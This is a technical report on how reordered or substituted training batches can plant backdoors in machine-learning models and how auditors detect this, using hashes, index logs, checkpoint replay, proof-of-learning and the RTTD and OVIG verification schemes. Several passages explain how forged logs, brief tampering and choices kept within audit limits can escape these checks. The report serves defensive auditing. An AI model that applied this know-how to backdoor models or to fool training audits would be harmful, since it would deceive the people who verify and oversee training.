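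| The input dimension, 1/ε and log(1/δ) are polynomially related, where ε and δ set the precision and failure probability of the features | Keeps the number of features and the error in flipping them under control |

Under these assumptions, the detector fails even if it has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The bands are a real statistical difference, and a moderate number of samples contains enough information to reveal them, but extracting that information would take too much computation. A second construction, for networks with another common type of unit, relies on the assumed hardness of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis.

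Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first construction with ordinary Python libraries. The secret vector reversed 86.9% of answers, or 99.8% with a stricter setting, while a random vector reversed about half. Accuracy was almost the same as for a clean model, and six statistical tests found no significant difference. This evidence is limited because the models had at most 128 input values, and Collins and colleagues do not claim that the lattice problem is hard at that size. They also checked the tests by comparing two clean models, which can show whether false alarms are rare but not whether the tests could detect a backdoor.

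The proof does not cover data order. It also depends on random weights that training never changes, whereas SGD normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive such training. Random numbers that pass every test a trainer can run may still have been tampered with, and that point does carry over to data order. As one remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the randomness.

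### Short interventions in a long run

An attacker who tampers only briefly doesn't need such subtle methods if the trainer checks only averages over the whole run. Suppose one epoch out of 100 is reordered from low to high. That epoch's position correlation of 1 raises the run's average by only 0.01, or two standard deviations, which would not trigger an alarm set at three.

A few altered batches are harder still to see. If m batches out of M each deviate by z standard deviations in the same direction, the average over all M shifts by

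m·z/√M

of its own standard deviations. A run of 100 epochs with batches of 32 has 156,300 batches. Five batches that each deviate by three standard deviations shift the average by 0.04. It would take nearly 400 such batches to shift it by three. Checking single batches doesn't solve the problem, because some honest batches deviate just as far.

Counting duplicates can reveal tampering that doesn't show up in the average. Shumailov and colleagues describe backdoor experiments in which they inserted up to 20 chosen batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten epochs, followed by 80 more, although a table caption mentions only ten. With 32 examples per batch, 20 chosen batches mean up to 640 extra uses of examples in an epoch, whereas honest sampling without replacement would give none.

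The trainer should make this count separately for each epoch, because a picture shown twice in one epoch and skipped in another still has the correct total for the run. Even a per-epoch count cannot detect reordering or reshuffling, which still use every example once.

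## Why is a changed order harder to prove afterwards than changed data?

An auditor who suspects changed data can check directly by comparing it with the original files. But when the order is in question, a statistical test can only show that honest shuffling would rarely produce it.

### A dataset has an original to compare with

The comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

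Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested an attack that could be detected with a hash but not from overall accuracy. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 sound recordings, then trained a network to recognise vehicles from them. On average over three seeds, the network mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks make up only about 3% of the recordings.

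Dahme's defence is a Merkle tree. A program hashes each recording together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Changing a single label changes the root, and the training program won't start if the root doesn't match the signed one. Checking one recording against the root takes about 14 further hashes. With a clean copy, an auditor can also list the 48 false labels, see what the attacker wanted, and train again without them.

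An order attack does not change the recordings, the labels or the root. The table's middle columns show which controls, according to Dahme, catch the label attack and a backdoor, which also adds a small patch to the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled recordings. The last column is inferred from the order attacks of Shumailov and colleagues.

| Control | False labels | Backdoor patch | Order attack |
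|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | No | No | Sometimes |
| Accuracy by class | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Hash of the label files | Yes | Partly | No |
| Hash of the spectrogram files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed output at every stage | Yes | Yes | Only if the order is one of the signed outputs |
| Search for unusual features | Partly | Yes | Only batch by batch |
| Inspecting the spectrograms | Partly | Yes | No |

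Some of Dahme's entries are doubtful. The label attack doesn't touch the spectrograms, so hashing those files alone would miss it. The backdoored network mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars even without the patch, so checking accuracy by class would have exposed that attack too.

A matching hash shows that the stored files were intact when someone computed it, but not that the model trained on them. It would not reveal an attacker who alters pictures on their way from the disk to the model. Changed data is still easier to prove than a changed order, because an auditor who learns what reached the model can compare every example with an original.

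### No order is correct unless someone fixed it

An order has no such original unless somebody fixed it beforehand, for instance by recording the seed and the code.

Even then, a mismatch can have an innocent cause. Marin began its 32-billion-parameter run with 8,192 sequences per batch. At step 18,500 spare computing capacity ran short, so the team continued on three groups of processors instead of four. It cut the batch to 7,680 sequences, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three, and went back to 8,192 at step 21,010. Every batch boundary after step 18,500 therefore differed from the original plan, and an auditor who had only that plan would see mismatches for most of the run.

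A changed label is suspicious in itself because it no longer matches the example, as when a picture of a truck is labelled as something else. In an order attack every example is genuine, so the auditor has to show that the sequence departed from the plan and that nobody authorised the change.

### A swap moves the model less than a replacement

With plain SGD, swapping two batches also leaves a smaller mark on the parameters than changing their contents. A swap changes only the part of the movement that contains η², so

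(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²·[H(B)·g(A) − H(A)·g(B)].

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) checked this formula on small networks. For learning rates up to 0.01, the measured gap was 99% to 100% of the predicted one.

Now suppose that A still comes first but an attacker replaces B with a different batch, C. Then

(A then C) − (A then B) ≈ −η·[g(C) − g(B)] + η²·[H(C) − H(B)]·g(A).

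The leading term here contains η only once. At a learning rate of 0.01, η is a hundred times larger than η².

In the one-parameter example from the first section, swapping A and B changed the result from −0.23 to −0.17, a difference of 0.06. Suppose that B is instead replaced by C, which has the loss 1.5(θ − 1)². This is B's loss with the target moved from −1 to 1, much as a false label would move it. Training on A brings θ to 0.1, and training on C then brings it to 0.37, which differs from the original −0.23 by 0.60.

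| Learning rate | Effect of swapping A and B | Effect of replacing B with C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 1,000 |

When an auditor retrains a model and compares the parameters, small differences caused by rounding and hardware can hide a changed order more easily than changed data.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* offers mixed evidence from a real model. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The experiment resumed training the 70-million-parameter version from its published starting point and measured how far the parameters were from the published ones after 128 steps. With the right dataset, the distance was 3.89. Turning off one of the shuffling stages raised it only to 3.93, although the model received different text at the start.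 Using the version of the Pile that still contained duplicates raised it to 5.06.

Up to this point the order mattered less than the data. But another copy of the right dataset, with the documents kept separate and also shuffled, gave a parameter distance of 5.14, slightly more than the wrong dataset did. The auditor therefore could not have determined from parameter distance alone whether the data or the order had changed.

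An attack can have a large effect even if each swap has a small one. LeDoux points out that order effects in a consistent direction grow in proportion to the number of steps, while random ones grow only with its square root. Over 10,000 steps, effects of one unit each would add up to 10,000 units if their direction were consistent and about 100 if it were random.

The formula for one swap is also poor at predicting the effect of order over a long run. Kwapong trained networks on two tasks in both orders and correlated the size of the bracketed term, measured early in the second task, with the distance between the final parameters. Across eight settings, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. So an auditor can't use the formula to calculate how far apart the final parameters from two orders should be.

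### Momentum narrows the gap

The comparison above assumes plain SGD, but many training programs use momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that with momentum, changing the order within a short stretch of training has an effect proportional to η. This happens because an early gradient stays in the average for more steps than a late one.

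With a momentum setting of 0.9 and an average that starts at zero, the first of two gradients has a weight of 0.19 after two steps and the second has 0.10. Repeating the one-parameter example with these settings gives a gap of about 0.035 for the swap and 0.06 for the replacement, so the tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Much of the swap's effect would fade with further training, because both gradients keep contributing through the average until each has counted almost in full. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, also rescales each step, which this calculation leaves out.

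Sweeney found that the effect of changing the order in a language model with a billion parameters grew as the learning rate to the power 1.99 under plain SGD, and to the power 1.00 with momentum.

In another experiment, Sweeney found that ordinary shuffling can even hide a real change in the data. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures, one with equal amounts of mathematics and code and one with a 70/30 split, using 25 shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the mixtures' average held-out losses differed by 0.0013, while the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0042. Comparing one run of each mixture would have reversed the sign of this difference in 43.7% of cases. At the lowest learning rate, the difference was larger than the standard deviation (0.0016 against 0.0011), and the sign was reversed in only 16.5% of cases.

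Changed data therefore tends to leave a larger trace than a changed order when training uses plain SGD with small steps. A more reliable advantage is that investigators can compare changed data with an original copy, whichever optimizer was used.

### What each record can establish

Suppose an attacker controls a storage server during a training run of 156,300 batches. For five of them, the server returns genuine pictures other than the ones requested. How much an auditor can find out later depends on what the trainer recorded.

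| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | How the model behaves now | Which of many possible orders produced it |
| Metrics averaged over each epoch | A collapse or a lasting loss of accuracy | The cause, and anything that lasted only a few batches |
| Seed and code version | The order the program should have used | Whether it used that order |
| Index log | The order the program requested | Whether storage returned those examples |
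| Hash of each delivered batch | Whether the expected examples reached the model at each step | Whether the logging code was honest |
| Checkpoints | The parameters at certain steps, against which to test the other records | What happened between those steps |

The seed lets the auditor recompute the intended order. The index log matches that order because it lists the pictures the sampler requested at each training step. The hashes of the delivered batches are the first record to reveal the attack. The auditor uses the intended order and a clean copy of the dataset to compute what each hash should have been, and finds five that don't match.

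One hash per batch shows when the substitution happened but not which pictures the server sent. If the trainer also stores a hash for every example, the auditor can look up the pictures too. Sorting the example hashes before combining them into a batch hash also helps, because the order inside a batch makes no difference beyond rounding and may vary with the hardware.

The hashing has to happen after the disk and the prefetching stage, since attack code could sit in either. If possible, the record should also go to a separate machine that lets the training job add entries but not change old ones. Dahme suggests publishing the dataset's root in an append-only log of this kind, and a trainer could do the same with batch hashes. This protects existing entries, but an attacker who controls the training program can still write false ones. Testing a log against checkpoints requires repeating part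 of the training.

Even an accurate record of the batches delivered to the model may not show which ones it learned from. Marin's training code skipped any update whose size exceeded the recent average by more than two standard deviations, so a batch could reach the model without changing its parameters. The log therefore needs to record at each step whether the program applied the update.

Detailed logs can help prove that the order was changed if trusted code hashed every batch at the point of delivery and the intended order is known. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* claims that even detailed logs would hardly help, which is too strong in that case but about right for a trainer who kept only the seed and the averages.

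### Storage space is seldom the obstacle

An index log for 50,000 examples over 100 epochs has 5 million entries and takes up 20 MB at 4 bytes per entry. A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) in sequences of 4,096 tokens uses about 3.66 billion sequences, so a log with 8 bytes per sequence takes up about 29 GB.

| Record | 50,000 examples, 100 epochs | 15 trillion tokens |
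|---|---|---|
| Index log | 20 MB | 29 GB |
| A 32-byte hash for each batch | 5 MB | 14 MB |
| A 32-byte hash for each example | 160 MB | 117 GB |

The figures for batch hashes are based on 32 examples per batch in the first column, while the second uses 8,192 sequences per batch, as in most of the Marin run. A checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 384 GB if it stores three 4-byte numbers per parameter (the value itself and the two running averages that AdamW keeps). That is as much space as thirteen complete index logs.

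Convenience can still lead a team to compute the order rather than store it. Marin used a simple shuffling formula because it took little compute and could calculate any position on the fly, without a table of the whole order. For the 6.4 trillion tokens of the final run, such a table would have taken about 13 GB, which is small for a disk but awkward to hold in memory on every machine. A team that computes the order this way can still log it during training.

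### What training software keeps by default

Several widely used tools preserve enough information to recompute the intended order. For example, PyTorch's sampler for training on several processors at once uses seed 0 unless the user chooses another (*Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*). Someone who has the code, the dataset and the number of processors can therefore often regenerate the intended order, even if nobody wrote the seed down.

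OLMo-core, the library behind the OLMo open language models, documents a more careful design in *data.data_loader*. Its loaders are deterministic, so the same settings and seed always give the same order. They also supply their state for each checkpoint, so an interrupted run can restore it and continue. According to the documentation, forgetting to call the reshuffling or resetting function will lead to "incorrect data order".

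OLMo-core can also compare fingerprints of the dataset, but one setting, off by default, makes it ignore a mismatch. An auditor should check whether anyone turned that setting on, because a run that ignored a mismatch may have continued with a different dataset.

MaxText, another library for training language models, computes a hash from the sequence length, the number format, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and the list of files. According to its documentation, a resumed run "would silently produce different batches" if any of these changed. The hash doesn't include the seed, so the trainer has to record it separately.

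These features exist to make runs repeatable after a crash. They save the planned order (the third row of the table of records), and an attacker who changes the order between the loader and the model leaves them intact. Recording what the model received takes extra code.

### Faults in shuffling that people overlooked

Accidental ordering errors give only a rough idea of how long a wrong order could go unnoticed, because an attacker would try to hide the change and because nobody can count the errors still undiscovered.

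One well-known fault affected random changes to pictures rather than their order. Training programs often load data with several parallel worker processes. These workers could all inherit the same state of the random number generator in NumPy, a numerical library, so different pictures received identical "random" crops. *Python seeds for random number generators with multiprocessing* described the problem in July 2019. Two years later, Tanel Pärnamaa also described it in a blog post whose title refers to thousands of affected open-source projects.

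The files on disk were correct throughout, and training still worked, so neither a hash nor a glance at the loss curve would have revealed the fault. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) reports that newer versions of PyTorch had fixed the fault but that, according to Pärnamaa, it remained in Keras, another training library. Trail of Bits, a security company, mentions order attacks in the same passage and offers an automatic check that flags the risky use of NumPy in source code. Such a check can catch a mistake in the project's own program, but it can't detect what a disk or an operating system does.

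The second fault affects the order directly. With PyTorch's sampler for several processors, the training code has to call set_epoch before each epoch. Otherwise, according to the documentation, "the same ordering will be always used". The program gives no error, and each epoch looks random on its own.

The set_epoch call is easy to forget. In the bug report *set_epoch for DistributedSampler*, ananyahjha93 could not find it in the trainer of PyTorch Lightning, a popular framework that runs the training loop for its users. Alexander, in *How to get DistributedRandomSampler to use a new random order*, found that PyTorch's C++ version repeated the same order in every epoch even with set_epoch, while the Python version didn't. Comparing two epochs in an index log would reveal either fault.

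Marin's faulty shuffle lasted for the largest share of its training run. Near step 190,000 of 192,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text remained stable. That combination suggests a change in the data rather than an unstable model, but the team had not changed the data mixture then. The team had separately begun to suspect that its shuffling formula was putting related texts into the same batches.

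*Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the new shuffle completely fixed the shift in training loss. The team also replaced the mathematics data in the same restart, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the shuffle. However, the report says held-out losses improved across the board, not only in the areas where the data changed. The team knew the shuffle formula and could recompute every batch, but they investigated only after noticing an odd loss curve.

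### Open runs that publish their order

Some projects publish the order of their training data. *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains the index maps for PolyPythia, a set of models that repeats the Pythia training with several seeds. The training software uses these maps to find which piece of text to deliver at each position, so an outsider can look up what a given model should have been trained on at a given step. Anyone who has the dataset, the settings and the seed can do something similar with the OLMo loaders.

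A published order states only what should have happened, and the actual training may have differed, as the Pythia models illustrate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model labelled "deduped" should have trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates. After other researchers raised doubts, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* resumed the training on both versions and compared the results with the published checkpoints. In the closest reproduction, the distance to the published checkpoint was 2.36 for the version with duplicates and 2.63 for the one without. The version with duplicates was also closer in the other hardware set-ups where both were tested, whereas the 70-million-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, as expected.

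The write-up calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that the model trained on the wrong dataset. Both versions of the Pile were public and anyone could have hashed them, but the hashes could not show which version the model had received. A published hash of the first batch delivered to the model would probably have been enough to tell, without any retraining.

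## Can a recorded order be checked by repeating the training?

As in the Pythia reproduction, an auditor who repeats training to check the recorded order can't expect an exact match, because retraining rarely produces exactly the same parameters, even when the log is accurate.

### Replaying a stretch of training

To replay a stretch of training, an auditor needs the checkpoints at its two ends, the index log for the steps between them and a clean copy of the data. The auditor also needs the learning rate, the seed for any random crops and, if the optimizer uses momentum, its running average at the earlier checkpoint. The procedure has four steps:

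1. Load the earlier checkpoint.
2. Fetch the examples that the log lists for the next step and repeat the update. Continue up to the step at which the trainer saved the later checkpoint.
3. Measure the distance between the repeated result and the saved one, usually as the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters.
4. Accept the log for this stretch if the distance is below a chosen tolerance.

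In the one-parameter example from the first section, replaying a false log that swaps batches A and B gives a result that differs from the saved checkpoint by 0.06. The check detects the false log if its tolerance is less than 0.06.

A checkpoint between the two batches would expose the swap more clearly. After one step, the parameter is at 0.10 if A came first and −0.30 if B did, a distance of 0.40. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance is 0.04 after one step and only 0.0006 after two. The distance is proportional to the learning rate η after one batch and to η² after both. Frequent checkpoints are therefore especially useful for detecting reordering.

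Replay can also reveal that a storage server returned different pictures from those listed in the index log. When the auditor trains on the listed pictures, the resulting model doesn't match the saved checkpoint.

Repeating a whole run takes about as much computation as the original, so an auditor would normally replay only randomly chosen stretches of it. The trainer should hand over all the checkpoints before learning which stretches the auditor will replay.

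### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as proof-of-learning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains that it was meant to show who had trained a model. Someone who steals a model has its parameters but no log, and inventing a complete, plausible log was supposed to take at least as much work as training the model.

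Later attacks undermined that assumption. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) describe two in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. In one, the thief invents a series of checkpoints so close together that each step is smaller than the tolerance, then adds noise to public images until their gradients are almost zero. In the other, the thief claims a learning rate so tiny that training on almost any data would keep the model within the tolerance. Both attacks require knowing the tolerance in advance, and an auditor could find the tiny learning rate suspicious. The noise-based attack also fails when the checkpoints are only a few steps apart.

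Researchers also tried to use order attacks for this purpose, looking for a sequence of genuine batches that would lead from a random starting point to the stolen model. According to Suliman and colleagues, this search was unlikely to succeed.

A dishonest training service has an easier task than a thief, because it already has the real checkpoints. It may need to falsify only the few steps where it used the wrong batches.

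### Forging a log

Shumailov and colleagues showed that genuine examples can imitate the gradient of a poisoned batch. Thudi and colleagues used the same idea to falsify a log, which they call forging. If another batch would have produced nearly the same update, the trainer can log that batch in place of the real one without changing the checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues were mainly concerned with unlearning, where a company promises to remove someone's data from a model. With a forged log, the company could claim never to have used the data and leave the model as it was.

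To replace one batch, the forger draws many random batches from the permitted data, calculates the checkpoint each would produce, and keeps the batch whose result is closest to the real next checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, trained on MNIST with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials. When the forger could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the error most, while swapping single images in the best batch helped only slightly.

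Larger batches help because averaging makes their updates more alike. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single example and b the batch size. For random batches,

P(update is at least ε away from the average update) ≤ σ²/(b·ε²).

If σ is 0.01 and b is 1,000, at least 90% of batches land within 0.001 of the average, so two random batches land within 0.002 of each other at least 81% of the time, even without a search. Thudi and colleagues use this bound to prove that, with large enough batches, forging can succeed at any tolerance above zero. The averaging that makes forging easier also weakens order attacks, so an attacker gains less from choosing the batches.

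Hiding an order attack is harder than hiding a single example. Thudi and colleagues let a log use the data in any order and any number of times, but the log of a normal epoch has to list every example exactly once. If a forger replaces one MNIST batch of 1,000 with 1,000 random images, about 983 images will appear twice in that epoch and about 983 will be missing. To avoid this, the forger would have to match all the epoch's batches together, and the last batch would have to use whatever images were left. Thudi and colleagues did not test such a log. If the auditor knows which order the seed should produce, the forger can't choose other batches.

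### Is an exact match possible?

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently at a saved checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples from the data leads to exactly the same next parameters. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some classed as forgeable under the earlier method.

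Two different batches can't have exactly the same average gradient if no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the other examples' gradients. If the two averages were equal, rearranging the equation would express one example's gradient as a weighted sum of others. The condition can hold only if the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples. LeNet-5 has 61,706 parameters, slightly more than the number of MNIST training images.

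The two results are compatible because they assume different tolerances. *zkUnlearner* calls a forgery exact if it matches with zero error and approximate if it matches with a small positive error. Thudi and colleagues demonstrate approximate forgery. Baluta and colleagues rule out exact forgery at the checkpoints they tested, and add that small errors grow during further training until the final models differ noticeably. That growth matters if someone continues training from a forged step, but a forger who keeps the original checkpoints never has to do so.

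Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance too strict for an auditor without the original hardware and software. They set the tolerance to the size of the differences that honest replays produce, and find that existing forgeries usually exceed it.

| Study | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thudi and colleagues | Any value above zero | Forging is possible if batches are large enough |
| Baluta and colleagues | Zero | No exact forgery at any checkpoint they sampled |
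| Suliman and colleagues | The size of honest replay errors | Existing forgeries are usually detectable |

Suliman and colleagues also altered images to construct batches with nearly the same gradient as the original. The altered images generally contained pixel values that no real image file could have. This method does not help someone hide an order attack, because the false log has to list real training examples.

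### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Training software often runs brief speed tests to choose the fastest routine for the hardware, and different routines may add the same numbers in a different order.

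Suliman and colleagues measured the effect by repeating single training steps ten times from saved checkpoints, at a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the largest differences for LeNet on MNIST. The last two rows show results for formats that store many of the numbers in 16 bits to save time.

| Replay | Largest distance from the saved checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, same type of graphics processor | 10⁻⁸ |
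| 32-bit, different type | 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit with deterministic settings, same type | 0 |
| 32-bit with deterministic settings, different type | 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

An auditor who measured the noise on one processor and set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an accurately recorded run from a different processor. But a looser tolerance also makes it easier for a forged record to pass.

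At the noise levels in the table, the forging error of 10⁻⁶ reported by Thudi and colleagues is 10 to 100 times too large to pass as ordinary 32-bit noise. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole batches in their own forging attacks, the errors were at least 10,000 times those from honest training in 32-bit and float16, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single example was much harder to detect. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. Forging worked best for examples that the model already handled well, because their gradients are small.

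This noise also limits which swaps an auditor can detect. Suppose the bracketed curvature term in the formula for a swap has size 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the swap moves the parameters by 10⁻⁴, which is at least 1,000 times the ordinary 32-bit noise in the table but only slightly more than the bfloat16 noise. A larger image network in the same study had bfloat16 noise of 6 × 10⁻⁴, which would hide the swap. If the two batches' gradients also differ by 1, a checkpoint saved between the batches would differ by 10⁻², well above all of these noise levels. These sizes are illustrative, because none of these studies measured a swap against replay noise.

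One way to remove the noise is to repeat the training on the same type of processor, with the same software and deterministic settings. The error was then exactly zero, so even a tiny swap in the order would be detectable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to control rounding so that different types of processor can get the same result. If one machine calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

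When training can be reproduced exactly, the auditor can compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Saving 24.9 million trained parameters after each of a million steps takes about 100 TB, but saving a 32-byte hash after each step takes only 32 MB. The auditor could retrain from one full checkpoint and find the first step at which the hashes differ. However, the record of rounding decisions takes up a lot of space.

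### Comparing several training services

A customer without the hardware for a replay can pay other companies to repeat part of the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called RTTD. One server does the whole training run in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps. For some randomly chosen stretches, the customer has several other servers repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint, then compares the resulting models.

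Honest servers should return similar models, so RTTD looks for the tightest cluster of distances between pairs of models. It then tests statistically whether the main server's distances belong to that cluster. The distance usually reflects the models' behaviour, measured by which parts of a picture influence their answers, rather than their parameters.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly (99.6%), and its one error was classifying an honest server as malicious. Accuracy fell to 74.0% when the stretch of training began with an untrained model, but the researchers expect later training to erase a backdoor planted that early. In tests with different numbers of servers, RTTD needed about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy. It also assumes that malicious servers don't cooperate.

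The extra computation is the number of repeated steps multiplied by the number of additional servers. With 16 servers, repeating one of 40 equal stretches adds 15/40, or 37.5%, to the computation used for training. If the main server tampers with only one stretch, the customer has a 2.5% chance of repeating it.

Jia and colleagues did not test reordering alone, since every malicious server in their experiments trained on data with a trigger. In a footnote, they acknowledge that reordering can create backdoors but argue that the update would look unusual next to one from a random batch. That is doubtful for a single step, because the attack by Shumailov and colleagues picks its batch from 300 random ones. Several such batches pushing the model in the same direction could stand out, however.

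RTTD also treats differences in order as ordinary noise. The honest servers used different random seeds, and Jia and colleagues list data order among the reasons honest servers' models differ. A sorted order that ruins the model would probably fall outside the cluster, but a shuffle carefully selected from honestly generated ones might not. If the customer gave every server the same order, the comparison would be closer to a replay.

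### OVIG

In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the customer fixes the data order before training and publishes it with the starting model, a fingerprint of the data, the seeds and the training settings. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and posts a fingerprint of the saved states on a blockchain. After that, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay.

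The committee calculates the gradient at both the replayed and the saved parameters on the same batch, takes the difference for each parameter, and compares the distribution of these differences with limits from honest runs on ten types of graphics processor. The average distance between the replayed and saved parameters can look normal when a few parameters are badly wrong, but the upper percentiles of this distribution would reveal them.

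| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest intervals rejected, same training settings | At most 0.433% |
| Honest intervals rejected, limits reused after a change of settings | 0.055% on average, at most 1.1% |
| One of ten micro-batches (parts of a batch) dropped | No attack passed |
| Outdated gradient used | No attack passed |
| Lower numerical precision than agreed | No attack passed |
| Input data slightly altered | No attack passed |

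The highest rejection rate, 1.1% per interval, came from applying limits measured on one text dataset to another. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about a quarter of the time if rejections were independent, so the committee should measure new limits when the data change.

Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew OVIG's limits and added as much of a harmful gradient as those limits allowed. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in a language model with 4 billion parameters when there was no check, and none when the attacker had to stay within the limits. A check based on parameter distance, as in proof-of-learning, also stopped the attack on this model when the committee compared every step, but it missed every attack when the saved states were 2,000 steps apart.

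OVIG would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation for a million training steps if states were saved every 2,000 steps and five committee members replayed 5% of the intervals. It would need 46.5 GiB of storage. By the same estimate, recording rounding decisions as Srivastava and colleagues do would need about 1,149 times as much storage.

The perfect detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens, which in this set-up is 25 of 500. An order backdoor whose few chosen batches all fall in one interval would therefore escape replay 95% of the time. A provider would have to tamper with about 56 intervals for the chance of being caught to reach 95%. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, which the provider loses if an audit fails, to make cheating unprofitable. This may not deter someone who cares more about the backdoor than the money.

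OVIG has not been shown to detect pure reordering either, because none of its tests changed only the order of genuine batches. It probably would detect it if the provider saved every step, since training on the wrong batch changes the gradient more than leaving out a tenth of the right one. With 2,000 steps between saved states, sorting all the batches in an interval might still be obvious, but swapping two would leave a smaller trace. The limits also have to allow for the noise of a long replay.

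### A truthful log of a harmful order

An attacker who controls the order from the start doesn't need to falsify anything. If someone searches for the seed that makes a credit-scoring model most biased and logs every batch correctly, the replay will match the original run to within hardware noise.

OVIG has the same limit. If an insider at the customer chooses the harmful seed before publishing the task, an honest provider will follow it and pass every audit. An auditor can use replay to confirm that the model trained on the recorded order, but not that the order was chosen innocently. The auditor would also need evidence, created before training, that nobody could steer the choice.

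## Can the finished model reveal the order of its training data?

Replay needs checkpoints, and often nobody kept them. The auditor may then have only the finished model and perhaps a log of the supposed order of its training data. Training leaves a faint trace of the actual order in a language model, and a statistical test can compare that trace with a log.

Without a log, there is no recorded order to check the model against. An epoch of 391 batches has about 10^845 possible orders, and no known method recovers the right one from the model's parameters. The mixture of data sources is easier to recover, but it is the same whatever the order. *WARP* (2026) estimated the mixture from the weights of two small language models, with a mean absolute error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small.

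### Recent examples leave a stronger trace

Training a model on a text raises the probability it gives that text. Later training on other data partly undoes this, so texts from late in training tend to keep more of the gain. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) divided a training set into ten parts and always trained on them in the same order. They measured how reliably an outsider could tell each part's examples from unseen ones. With a constant learning rate, the last parts were much easier to recognise than the first. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found the same tendency, although longer texts were often easier to recognise too.

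According to *Position* (2026), early experiments suggested that order made no difference to memorisation, but later studies with better methods found that it did. One of these later studies, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), also found that the immediate effect of a training step was stronger early in the training of the Pythia models, which works against the tendency for models to remember recent data better.

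The learning rate can shift the peak. When Lu and colleagues lowered it towards the end of training, the last parts of the data became harder to recognise again, because the final updates were too small to change the model much. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured finished models' losses on their training batches, in the order they were used. In one run the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its maximum after 70% of the steps, and the model did best on batches from before the drop. The shape of this loss curve is largely predictable from the learning rate, the batch size, the amount of data and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. An auditor can therefore compare the model's likelihoods with a predicted curve instead of assuming that they rise until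 the end of training.

The trace also varies between examples. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that updates from other data constantly overwrite texts that a model memorised through repetition. After the early part of training, these updates hardly disturbed texts memorised without repetition, on average.

### Matching a model to a training order

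*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the recency effect to test whether one developer's model derives from another's. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible beneath later writing.

For each sampled training text, the test calculates

score = log-likelihood under the tested model − log-likelihood under a reference model.

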